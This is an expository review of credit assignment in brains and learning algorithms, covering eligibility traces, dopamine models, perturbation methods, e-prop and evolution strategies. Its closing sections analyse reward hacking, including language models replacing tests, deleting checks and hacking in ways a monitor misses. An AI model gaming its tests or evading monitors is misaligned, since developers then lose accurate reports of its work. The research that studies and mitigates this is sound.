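Theorists assumed that eligibility traces existed long before anyone measured one directly. In *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) estimate that a useful trace for simple actions lasts roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds. Their example is a baby reaching for a bottle, where each attempt takes about a second and the third succeeds. A trace much shorter than a second would disappear before the reward, while a much longer one would reinforce the two failed attempts almost as strongly as the successful one.

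Their review covers experiments published between 2014 and 2017. Experimenters activated a synapse, waited, and then supplied the third factor, usually a neuromodulator (a chemical that alters how neurons respond and change). Each delay in the table starts when the synaptic activity ends.

| Synapses | Third factor | Effect | Longest delay reported to work | Delay that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
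| Striatum (nucleus accumbens) | Dopamine | Strengthening | 1 s | 4 s |
| Visual and prefrontal cortex | Noradrenaline | Strengthening | 5 s | 10 s |
| Visual and prefrontal cortex | Serotonin | Weakening | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | Strengthening instead of weakening | about 1 min | 10 min |
| Hippocampus | Plateau potential, a long electrical event in the receiving neuron | Strengthening | about 2 s | – |

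The striatum result matches the theory most closely. The striatum helps select actions and receives dopamine signals related to reward. Dopamine strengthened the synapses if it came during the paired activity or up to a second after it ended, but not if it came about a second before the pairing began. CaMKII, an enzyme inside the activated part of the synapse, stayed active for roughly the same period, so it may be part of the physical trace.

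The cortical results suggest that strengthening and weakening have separate traces with different durations and different neuromodulators. A single signed number e is therefore too simple to describe these synapses.

The hippocampal results fit the theory less well. In the experiment with the one-minute delay, dopamine was present for about ten minutes, too long for a brief reward signal. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that this longer trace may help stabilise memories instead of assigning credit to actions. In the experiment with plateau potentials, the third factor was an event in the receiving neuron, and the synapses also strengthened when that event came before their input. The experimenters believed that presynaptic activity alone set the trace. Gerstner and colleagues think the receiving neuron must also have been partly excited, and propose testing this by activating a single input.

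All these experiments show that a synapse can store a trace and convert it later. Most of them used slices of brain tissue and repeated artificial stimulation, so they don't show how much an animal's ordinary learning depends on this process.

### Delays longer than the trace

A trace with a time constant of one second falls to about 0.00005 of its original size after ten seconds. Animals can learn from rewards that arrive later than that, so some other mechanism must link those rewards to the earlier activity.

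One possible solution is a critic, whose TD errors can move credit back from one event to the previous one if recognisable events occur between the action and the reward. The trace then has to last only from one event to the next. If events are two seconds apart, 14 per cent of the same trace remains when the next TD error arrives. Frémaux and Gerstner add that TD-based rules can learn in a few trials, while rules based on the covariance of reward and activity typically need thousands. But TD learning requires neurons that already represent the relevant states, and a separate process has to learn those representations.

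Neural activity can also carry information across the delay. A recurrent network may keep a record of an earlier event in its firing, as Miconi's network did, so that the relevant neurons are still active when the reward comes. Temporary changes in synaptic strength could also carry this information.

Much longer traces exist, but they are less useful for identifying which action led to the reward. Strong activity can leave a synaptic tag that lasts about an hour, and dopamine during that period can help make the change in synaptic strength permanent. An hour of behaviour contains thousands of actions, so a reward would reinforce many that had nothing to do with it. The tag is better suited to selecting which memories are kept.

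Another way to deal with a long delay is to wait for the reward and then search memory for what came before it. Some researchers now think dopamine supports this kind of learning.

### Does dopamine carry a TD error?

Dopamine neurons send branching fibres to large parts of the brain, so many synapses receive roughly the same signal. These neurons respond strongly to unexpected rewards. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a reward, the neurons respond to the cue and less to the reward. The TD error behaves in the same way, so it became the standard explanation of dopamine's role in learning.

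*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenged the TD account of dopamine. TD learning predicts what will follow a cue, whereas the paper's model, ANCCR, starts from a reward and estimates whether the cue came before it more often than expected by chance. ANCCR then uses Bayes' rule to turn this backward association into a prediction. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

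They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice and compared it with the predictions of both models. ANCCR predicted the results in the table, while the TD models they considered predicted different results.

| Experiment | Their prediction from TD learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar water at random times, every 12 s on average, for mice that had never had it | Response to the sugar falls slightly with experience | It rose in every mouse |
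| The same experiment, comparing short and long waits | Larger response after a short wait | Larger response after a long wait |
| Delay between cue and reward extended from 3 s to 9 s | Response to the cue falls | No significant change, although licking adapted |
| Cue presented without any reward | Response to the cue disappears as the mice stop licking | It remained after they stopped |
| Second cue during the wait for the first cue's reward | Negative response to the second cue | Positive but weaker response |

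Simple TD models have difficulty explaining these results, but their predictions depend on what we assume the animal treats as a state. In the last experiment, Jeong and colleagues assumed that the second cue restarts the wait, which makes the reward seem further away. A TD learner that kept track of both pending rewards would raise its estimate of future reward at the second cue.

When they also delivered extra rewards without any cue, the dopamine response to the original cue fell quickly. A TD model that represents only the time between cue and reward predicts no change. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* describes a similar experiment in rats, where a causal model also fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model.

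Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two theories. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave two groups of mice the same amount of extra water in trials without odour A, one group without warning and the other after a new odour, C.

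When the extra water was uncued, both licking and the dopamine response to odour A fell substantially. When odour C cued it, licking didn't change significantly and the dopamine response fell much less. A simple backward association between reward and odour A can't explain this difference, because half of all rewards now followed odour A in both groups.

TD learning can explain this difference if the model also represents the time between trials. The response to odour A is the rise in predicted reward when the odour appears, γV(after the odour) − V(before it). Uncued water raises the value of the period before the odour, so the rise is smaller. If odour C announces the extra water, the period without an odour predicts less reward.

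A TD model's predictions still depend heavily on the choice of states. A model with perfect timing between trials wrongly predicted the same fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues found a representation that worked, and recurrent networks trained with TD learning developed a similar one on their own, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose theirs just to fit the data. A commentary on the study, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes (2025)*, concludes that dopamine carries a TD error calculated from what the animal believes about the task.

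*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward account by arguing that the mice may have generalised between odours A and C because both came before the same reward. Every reward in the second group still followed one of these odours, which would protect the association with odour A, whereas uncued rewards would weaken it. Replacing odour C with a cue that mice don't confuse with odour A could test this explanation. If the protection remained, generalisation could not explain it.

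Standard TD learning also has difficulty explaining how much an animal learns from each reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that learning per reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards. Learning therefore took about the same total training time even when the number of cue-reward experiences varied 20-fold. Adding states for the time between trials to a TD model did not reproduce the effect, although the model could be given a learning rate that depends on the interval. The three-factor rule would need a similar change, because with a fixed η, ten times as many rewards in an hour should initially produce about ten times as much learning. To match these data, either η or the broadcast signal would have to be larger when rewards are rare.

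## How do local learning rules compare with backpropagated policy gradients on long tasks?

A local rule such as node perturbation usually needs many more trials than backpropagation, because it estimates the gradient from random variation instead of calculating it. How many more trials a longer task requires depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the neurons has to change at every step, but noise in the weights can stay the same for a whole trial, so weight noise suits long tasks better than researchers once thought. Since 2025, they have used it to train language models with billions of parameters. E-prop instead keeps the part of backpropagation that a synapse can compute locally, and has matched a backpropagated actor-critic on at least one video game.

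### The cost of guessing the gradient

Weight perturbation adds a small random amount to every weight, runs a trial and compares the result with that of a trial without noise. It then moves the weights in the direction of the noise if the result improved, and in the opposite direction if it got worse. Node perturbation adds the noise to each neuron's input instead.

In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how much slower these methods are than following the exact gradient. Their network had N inputs, M outputs and no hidden layer. For each new random input, it had to match the output of a teacher network with the same structure. The table gives each method's speed at its best learning rate, with an example for 100 inputs and 10 outputs.

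| Method | Share of the error removed per example | Examples needed to remove 63% of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1/N | 100 |
| Node perturbation | 1/(MN) | 1,000 |
| Weight perturbation | 1/(MN²) | 100,000 |

In a network with M outputs and MN weights, node perturbation learns M times slower than the exact gradient, and weight perturbation learns MN times slower. Only one direction of change in the weights follows the gradient, so a random weight perturbation mostly points elsewhere. The noise in the resulting update is about √(MN) times as large as the signal, and averaging it out takes about MN samples. Node perturbation is faster than weight perturbation because it searches only M directions.

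The noise limits how large the learning rate can be. When Werfel and colleagues gave all three methods the same very small learning rate, their average learning curves were identical, apart from a small residual error from the noise. A small nonlinear network with one hidden layer behaved the same way. As they raised the learning rate, weight perturbation failed first, then node perturbation.

### Why duration changes the ranking

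Each trial in that analysis had a single step. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, extended it to trials with many steps and one error score E at the end. The two rules are then

weight perturbation: Δwᵢⱼ = −(η/σ²) (E_noisy − E) ξᵢⱼ

node perturbation: Δwᵢⱼ = −(η/σ²) (E_noisy − E) Σₜ ξᵢ(t) rⱼ(t)

where ξ is the noise, σ² its variance, η the learning rate and rⱼ(t) the activity of input j. The sum over t is the eligibility trace. Node perturbation needs new noise at each step because constant noise would test only a change in the neuron's average input. Weight perturbation needs just one draw per trial, since the weights themselves stay constant during a trial.

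Their linear network had 100 inputs and 10 outputs, and trials lasted 50 to 200 steps. It received the same input sequence in every trial and had to produce a fixed output sequence. The inputs contained N_eff independent patterns, a number that can't exceed the number of steps, T. The expected error after n trials is

E(n) = (E(0) − E_f) aⁿ + E_f, with a = 1 − 2ηα² + η²α⁴(M N_eff + 2)

where E_f is the residual error and α² is the strength of each input pattern. The term with −2η is the progress from following the gradient, and the last term is the damage from random changes to the weights. At the best learning rate, a = 1 − 1/(M N_eff + 2).

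This formula is the same for both methods and does not contain T. Weight perturbation disturbs all MN weights, but if a combination of weights doesn't affect the output, disturbing it does no harm. In node perturbation, the trace leaves those combinations unchanged. Both methods therefore have to contend with noise in only M N_eff directions. They differ in the residual error:

weight perturbation: E_f ≈ σ²M²N_eff / 8

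node perturbation: E_f ≈ σ²M²T / 8

Here σ² measures how strongly the noise disturbs the output, which Züge and colleagues kept equal for both methods. With their value of σ = 0.04, the formulas give these results:

| Steps per trial | Independent input patterns | Trials to remove 63% of the excess error | Residual error, weight perturbation | Residual error, node perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
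| 50 | 50 | 502 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,002 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 100 | 1,002 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,002 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Once the number of input patterns stops growing, longer trials raise the residual error of node perturbation but not of weight perturbation. Node perturbation adds random noise at every step, producing many output sequences that no setting of the weights could reproduce. These variations change the score but don't help the network learn. Weight perturbation avoids this because it produces only outputs that some setting of the weights would give. The residual error disappears as the noise shrinks towards zero, so the difference matters only when the noise is fairly large. Node perturbation also improves if its noise changes about as slowly as the inputs do.

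Weight perturbation does worse when each trial covers only part of the task, because it also randomly changes what the network learned in other trials, while node perturbation changes only the weights that the trial used. If the network has to learn 50 input patterns but sees 10 per trial, the time constants are about 510 trials for node perturbation and 2,510 for weight perturbation. The original analysis covers the extreme case, in which a trial has one step and reveals one of N patterns.

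Züge and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. In one task, a network of 500 neurons with fixed internal connections had to trace a butterfly over 500 steps, and weight perturbation reached a lower final error than node perturbation. On Miconi's delayed comparison task, both methods and Miconi's rule reached perfect accuracy within 2,000 trials in the median run. Finally, they tested the methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, treating each batch of images as one trial. With 1,000 images per batch, weight perturbation reached about 92 per cent accuracy and node perturbation 86 per cent. With one image per batch, weight perturbation reached only 69 per cent. Backpropagation reached 95 to 98 per cent, depending on the batch size.

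The brain could plausibly use either rule. Züge and colleagues estimate that learning a one-second movement involves 10 to 100 effective time steps and around 10 input dimensions, a range in which neither rule has a large advantage. Weight perturbation should cause random synaptic drift unrelated to neural activity. Experimenters observe such drift, though it could have other causes.

### e-prop: the part of backpropagation that runs forward

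Perturbation methods ignore almost everything about the network's structure. Backpropagation through time uses all of it but has to work backwards from the end. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, found a way to split the gradient into a local part and a part that comes from outside the synapse:

dE/dWⱼᵢ = Σₜ Lⱼ(t) eⱼᵢ(t)

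The trace eⱼᵢ(t) describes how the weight from neuron i to neuron j has affected the firing of neuron j, through that neuron's own internal state. The synapse can update it at every step as the network runs. The learning signal Lⱼ(t) describes how the firing of neuron j affects the error. With the exact learning signal, this equation gives the same gradient as backpropagation through time.

The exact signal is not available at step t, because a spike can still affect the error later, either through slow changes in the neuron's own state or by making other neurons fire. The trace already covers the slow changes. e-prop ignores the effects through other neurons and uses only the spike's direct effect on the output, so it is biased, unlike node and weight perturbation with small noise.

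How far back e-prop can assign credit depends on the slowest variable inside the neuron. In the simplest model, the neuron's only internal variable is its membrane voltage, which decays with a time constant of about 20 milliseconds, so nothing useful remains of the eligibility trace after a second. Bellec and colleagues added neurons whose firing threshold rises after each spike and then recovers. With a recovery time constant of two seconds, 61 per cent of the threshold's contribution to the trace remains after one second.

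The researchers tested e-prop on a task in which the network saw cues on its left and right and later had to turn towards the side with more cues. Each trial lasted 2.25 seconds. The cues came in the first 1.05 seconds, and the learning signal was zero until the last 0.15 seconds. e-prop solved the task, though it took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time. Without the adapting neurons, even backpropagation failed. When the researchers placed extra layers between the recurrent network and its output, backpropagation still worked but e-prop did not, because all the credit then had to pass through other neurons.

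The version that learns from rewards adds a critic:

ΔWⱼᵢ(t) = −η δₜ F_γ[ Lⱼ(t) ēⱼᵢ(t) ]

Here δₜ is the TD error, ē is a smoothed copy of the trace, and F_γ is a running sum that decays by a factor γ at each step. The learning signal L compares the action taken with the probabilities the network had assigned. Apart from its sign, the product Lē approximates the score, so the rule is an actor-critic with traces in which e-prop replaces backpropagation. An ordinary three-factor rule uses only the broadcast δₜ, but e-prop also needs a separate signal for each neuron, which is a much stronger assumption about the brain. The feedback weights that produce these signals do not have to match the output weights exactly, since fixed random feedback weights also worked on the cue task.

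Bellec and colleagues compared e-prop with A3C, an actor-critic method that trains many agents in parallel by backpropagation, on two Atari games. On Pong, e-prop reached a competitive score. On Fishing Derby, it matched LSTM networks trained by backpropagation. It did this with one agent, no stored trajectories and a few hundred recurrent spiking neurons. Training started with short episodes and gradually lengthened them. This may have mattered, because a similar curriculum helped language models with chained arithmetic problems. The two methods also trained different kinds of network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping part of the gradient.

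e-prop takes about as much computation per step as running the network. Computing the full gradient forward in time takes about n⁴ multiplications per step for n neurons, compared with n² for e-prop, or a million times as many for a network of 1,000 neurons. An earlier version of the work, Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time*, also combined the traces with learned predictions of future gradients. This sometimes outperformed backpropagation through time, though the predictor would need a biological explanation of its own.

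### Spreading the learning signal by diffusion

e-prop performs worse when only a few neurons receive a learning signal directly. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, tested whether the signal could instead spread through the tissue, as neuromodulators do. They placed spiking neurons on a grid and gave the network only 10 per cent of the possible feedback connections. At each one-millisecond step, 75 per cent of the signal at a neuron survived and spread evenly over that neuron's position and its eight neighbours.

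Across 20 runs per task, diffusion improved e-prop's performance at generating a pattern, comparing two cues and counting cues, and narrowed its gap with backpropagation through time. The benefit did not depend on the exact rate of decay, and networks with random connections gained about as much as those with mostly local ones.

Only about 6 per cent of the diffusing signal remains after ten milliseconds, so the eligibility trace still has to bridge the delay between cue and decision. Diffusion mainly helps determine which neurons to change. The learning signals in these tests were errors calculated from the correct answer. A network that learns from reward would have much noisier signals to diffuse.

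### How close have perturbation methods come?

On some tasks, perturbation now nearly matches backpropagation. *Effective Learning with Node Perturbation in Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) introduces the best-performing version, activity-based node perturbation. It measures how much each neuron's total input changed between a noisy and a clean run, including changes caused by noise elsewhere in the network, so the learner doesn't need to know what noise was added where.

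In *Gradient-free training of recurrent neural networks using random perturbations*, García Fernández, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) extended this method to recurrent networks. The extended method came close to backpropagation through time at predicting a chaotic time series, repeating a sequence after a ten-step delay and forecasting temperatures up to 48 hours ahead. It also remained stable in networks of up to 3,000 units, while ordinary node and weight perturbation did much worse and often became unstable.

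These networks received an error at every step, and García Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suited to delayed or sparse rewards. They also drew new weight noise at every step, which removes the main advantage of weight perturbation on long trials. Their poor result for weight perturbation therefore doesn't contradict the theory of Züge and colleagues.

*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports that weight perturbation reached about 97 per cent with larger batches and about 450,000 updates, up from the earlier 92 per cent. Backpropagation reached 97.5 to 98. With batches of 4,000 images, that many updates meant going through the training set 30,000 times. After ten passes, weight perturbation scored 90.2 per cent and backpropagation 97.4, while a network with five hidden layers trained by weight perturbation scored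 73.1. Weight perturbation can therefore nearly match backpropagation on this task, but it needs far more passes through the data. The task has no delay between action and reward, so it tests only how well the method copes with many weights.

### Evolution strategies for language models

An evolution strategy is weight perturbation with a population. In Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, each update starts by making 30 copies of a language model and adding different Gaussian noise εᵢ to all the weights of each. Every copy answers training questions, always choosing its most probable next token, and the update is

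θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

where α is the learning rate, N is 30 and Zᵢ is the copy's reward, standardised across the population as GRPO does within a group. All the randomness in a response comes from one draw of noise, however many tokens the response contains.

In a variant of the coin example, a single logit sets the chance of heads for all 100 flips, and only the first flip affects the reward. The policy gradient still needs about 99 trajectories to average out the noise, and about 999 for 1,000 flips. An evolution strategy perturbs the logit once and then always picks the more probable side. The reward is 1 whenever the perturbation is positive, so one trajectory is enough at any length. But the evolution strategy needs about 1.6 more trajectories for each extra parameter that has no effect on the flips, because its update moves that parameter at random, while the policy gradient leaves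 it unchanged.

By that count, a model with 4 billion parameters would need more than 6 billion trajectories per update. In practice, a population of 30 was enough. The table gives percentage accuracy on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO used groups of 30, and all methods evaluated the same number of training samples.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
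|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the evolution strategy had a smaller advantage over GRPO with a newer 4-billion-parameter model. After 300 updates, it scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. GRPO's poor performance with the earlier models may therefore explain part of the earlier gap.

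Their measurements also help explain why such a small population can work. If the weights moved entirely at random, their squared distance from the starting point would grow as α²dT/N, where d is the number of parameters and T is now the number of updates. For 4 billion parameters, the predicted distance after 100 updates is about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3, so almost all of the movement was noise. This noise did little harm to performance on the trained task because moving the weights in most directions hardly affects it, as in the linear networks of Züge and colleagues. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving the weights a distance of only 1.0.

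A direction that is irrelevant to one task may matter to another. When the model learned the four tasks in sequence, with 100 updates per task, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. With 300 updates per task, performance on the earlier tasks dropped sharply. However, the evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions.

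Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it only for short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to output meaningless symbols when the penalty for departing from the original model was weak or absent. The evolution strategy did not, even with no penalty. They suggest that the evolution strategy favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly, which this kind of reward hack might not do. They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from one simple reward.

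Evolution strategies need much less memory than PPO or GRPO because they have no backward pass and can regenerate their noise from a stored random seed. In principle they should also suit long agent tasks, because the number of noise draws doesn't grow with the number of turns. However, these studies tested only single responses. If every perturbed copy fails a hard task, the rewards are all equal and an evolution strategy learns as little from them as GRPO does.

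The table compares the main families on tasks where the reward comes at the end.

| Family | Source of noise | Effect of a longer trial | Bias | Memory | Need for a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagated policy gradient | Choice of each action | Noise grows with the number of actions | None with full returns | Trajectory and network activity for the backward pass | Optional, but reduces noise |
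| Backpropagated actor-critic with λ below 1 | Choice of each action | Less noise, but early credit depends on the critic | Errors in the critic | As above, plus the critic | Needs a critic |
| Reward-based e-prop | Choice of each action | Credit fades with the neuron's slowest variable | Omits effects through other neurons | A few traces per synapse | Needs a critic for the TD error |
| Node perturbation | Every neuron, at every step | Residual error grows with the number of steps | None with small noise and a trace that does not fade | One trace per synapse | Optional, but reduces noise |
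| Reward-modulated Hebbian rule (R-STDP) | Variation in neural activity | Early activity gets less credit as the trace fades | Any error in the baseline | One trace per synapse | Needs an accurate one for each task |
| Weight perturbation and evolution strategies | All weights, once per trial | No direct effect, but harder if the task gains dimensions | None with small noise | The noise or its random seed | Optional, but reduces noise |

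## What do these methods learn when the reward is wrong?

Every method compared so far learns to raise the reward it receives, whether or not that reward measures what the designer wanted. In a boat-racing game that researchers described in 2016, the agent earned points for collecting power-ups, so it learned to circle and collect them instead of following the track. More accurate credit assignment would not have prevented this, and might have helped the agent learn to circle sooner, because the circling did earn points.

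### When is a reward hackable?

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, such as the share of software tests passed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy that ranks outputs differently from the true reward. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gains proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

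Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the risk precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. Within that set, raising the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

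In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 per room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed plan, this proxy is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

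Even the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets a proxy return of 0.5, while one that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0. Their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When the set of policies includes all those that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions rank policies differently and neither sum is constant, some change in the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds when the set is limited to near-optimal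 policies or to nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies, such as the robot's fixed plans, but policy-gradient methods adjust probabilities continuously and can't rely on that exception.

The definition counts a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one, and it includes pairs of policies that training would never reach. The theorem therefore shows that hacking is almost always possible, but whether it happens depends partly on how the learning algorithm responds to errors in the reward.

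### Baselines leave the error in place

Write the proxy reward for a trajectory as R(τ) + u(τ), where R is the true reward and u is the error. The policy gradient splits in the same way:

∇J_proxy = E[ R(τ) Σₜ zₜ ] + E[ u(τ) Σₜ zₜ ]

When the reward is wrong, the policy gradient is the sum of a term that improves the true return and a term that increases the error in the reward. A valid baseline changes neither term, because its product with the score (the gradient of the action's log-probability) averages to zero.

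An error contributes to the second term only if it is correlated with what the agent does, so the dangerous errors are those that the agent's actions can increase. If a grader adds the same bonus to every trajectory, a baseline removes it. If the grader reverses one pass-or-fail result in ten at random, the average proxy reward is 0.1 + 0.8R, so the gradient shrinks to 80 per cent of its size but keeps its direction.

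Suppose that in the 100-flip example the designer wants heads on the first flip, which earns a reward of 1, but a scoring fault adds 0.5 for heads on the second. The expected gradient is 1/4 for the first logit and 1/8 for the second. The table shows how many trajectories the agent must average before each gradient estimate is two standard errors above zero.

| Baseline | Flip 1 (intended task) | Flip 2 (scoring fault) |
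|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 52 |
| Constant, 0.75 | 1 | 16 |
| Value of a state that records earlier flips | 1 | 1 |

Reducing noise helps the agent learn both the intended task and the exploit. The more selective methods have the same limitation. Return redistribution preserves each policy's expected proxy return, including the proxy's error, and counterfactual baselines subtract only the effects of luck. If an agent earns a reward by editing the test that grades it, the edit caused the reward, so an accurate method will credit the edit.

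### How GRPO magnifies small errors

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which discards the size of the differences. Take eight responses, seven with the same reward and one that scores higher by d. The mean is d/8 above the seven equal rewards, so the top response exceeds it by 7d/8. The standard deviation is √7 × d/8. The top response's advantage is therefore

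(7d/8) / (√7 × d/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each of the others gets −0.38. The gap d has cancelled, so a gap of 0.01 produces the same update as a gap of 1. With RLOO, the top response's advantage would be d itself. Implementations of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this makes little difference unless the gap is similarly small.

Suppose the proxy gives 1 for a correct answer and, by mistake, another 0.01 for a confident tone. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, a confident correct answer gets an advantage only about 0.02 higher than the other correct ones. If all eight answers are wrong and one sounds confident, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones.

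Such ties were common in Xu and Ding's GRPO run, and if a scoring error varied within the tied groups, their entire gradient would come from that error. GRPO also magnifies small real improvements, so the scaling is harmful only when the small differences are mostly errors.

### The critic as a second target

An actor-critic method can also reward the policy for an error in the critic. Suppose the critic predicts V(s) + c(s), where V is the correct value under the proxy reward and c is the critic's error. The TD error becomes

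δₜ + γc(sₜ₊₁) − c(sₜ)

If a learned critic overrates a state, an action that leads to that state earns credit even when no reward follows. For example, a critic might predict success whenever a coding agent's transcript contains the sentence "all tests pass", because that sentence usually preceded success in the critic's training data. The policy could then gain credit just for writing the sentence.

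The policy can exploit the critic's errors only when λ is below 1, because at λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline. With a lower λ, an action that leads the critic to predict too much reward gets full credit for the rise in the prediction, while the later fall counts mainly against the actions just before it.

When a critic overrates some states, further training can correct the error. As the policy visits those states more often without success, the new data should lower the critic's predictions, unless the network cannot distinguish those states from good ones. More data cannot correct an error in the reward, because an accurate critic learns to predict the faulty reward. Freezing a critic and using its scores as the reward, as in *Unlocking the Critic*, also prevents further training from correcting the critic's errors.

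### Which reward errors do harm?

The effect of an error also depends on what the policy already tends to produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a policy that chooses among complete outputs for a single prompt. In the simplest case, each output y has its own logit, which changes during training at the rate

π(y) [ r(y) − V ]

where r(y) is the proxy reward and V is the policy's current average reward.

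By this formula, reward errors do little damage in two cases. If an output's incorrect reward is below average, the output becomes less likely, which is harmful only if it was one of the best. If an output is very improbable, the factor π(y) keeps its influence small. Longer training weakens this second protection, because the output's initial probability must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time to guarantee that its influence stays small.

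Other errors can speed up learning. Suppose the best output earns 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.3, and all others earn −1. The average reward is −0.44, and the mediocre output's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best one's. As the mediocre output comes to dominate the policy, the average approaches 0.8 and learning almost stops. If a faulty reward gave the mediocre output −1 as well, only the best output would be above average, and the policy would move directly towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the mediocre output can delay learning for arbitrarily long if the best output's initial probability is low enough. They also observed the stall in simulations with these three reward values.

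By the same mechanism, an error in the proxy reward can do harm without causing reward hacking. If a common but bad output gets a middling proxy reward, training can stall on that output even though the best output still scores highest.

Shang and colleagues compared two rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. Each response had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with the partial-credit reward but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the partial-credit reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial difficulty was not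 the only factor.

Predicting which learned reward model will train a language model well is harder. Developers usually measure how often a reward model ranks the preferred output first. Shang and colleagues changed this measure to ignore mistakes in which every rejected output scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted better which of 13 reward models would produce the largest improvement, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These tests used a reward model as the true reward, so the comparison is approximate.

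### Restricting and routing the gradient

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

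Their remedy first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions. With this restriction, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. Two passes appear to take about 190 steps, based on the paper's batch settings, and two of the three versions avoided hacking only until about step 200. The most restrictive version avoided it for all 400 steps. For the other two, there is stronger evidence that the remedy delays hacking than that it prevents it.

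Another approach uses a monitor that detects some of the hacks. Penalising those hacks corrects the reward only where the monitor works, and the errors it misses still contribute to the gradient. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the code to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the check that it had used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first.

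With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the check in about 26 per cent of trajectories, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, changes structural credit, meaning which weights learn from each trajectory. It doesn't change the reward or which actions get it. GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model and trains both on each trajectory unless the monitor flags it. Flagged trajectories train only the second set, which the developers delete after training.

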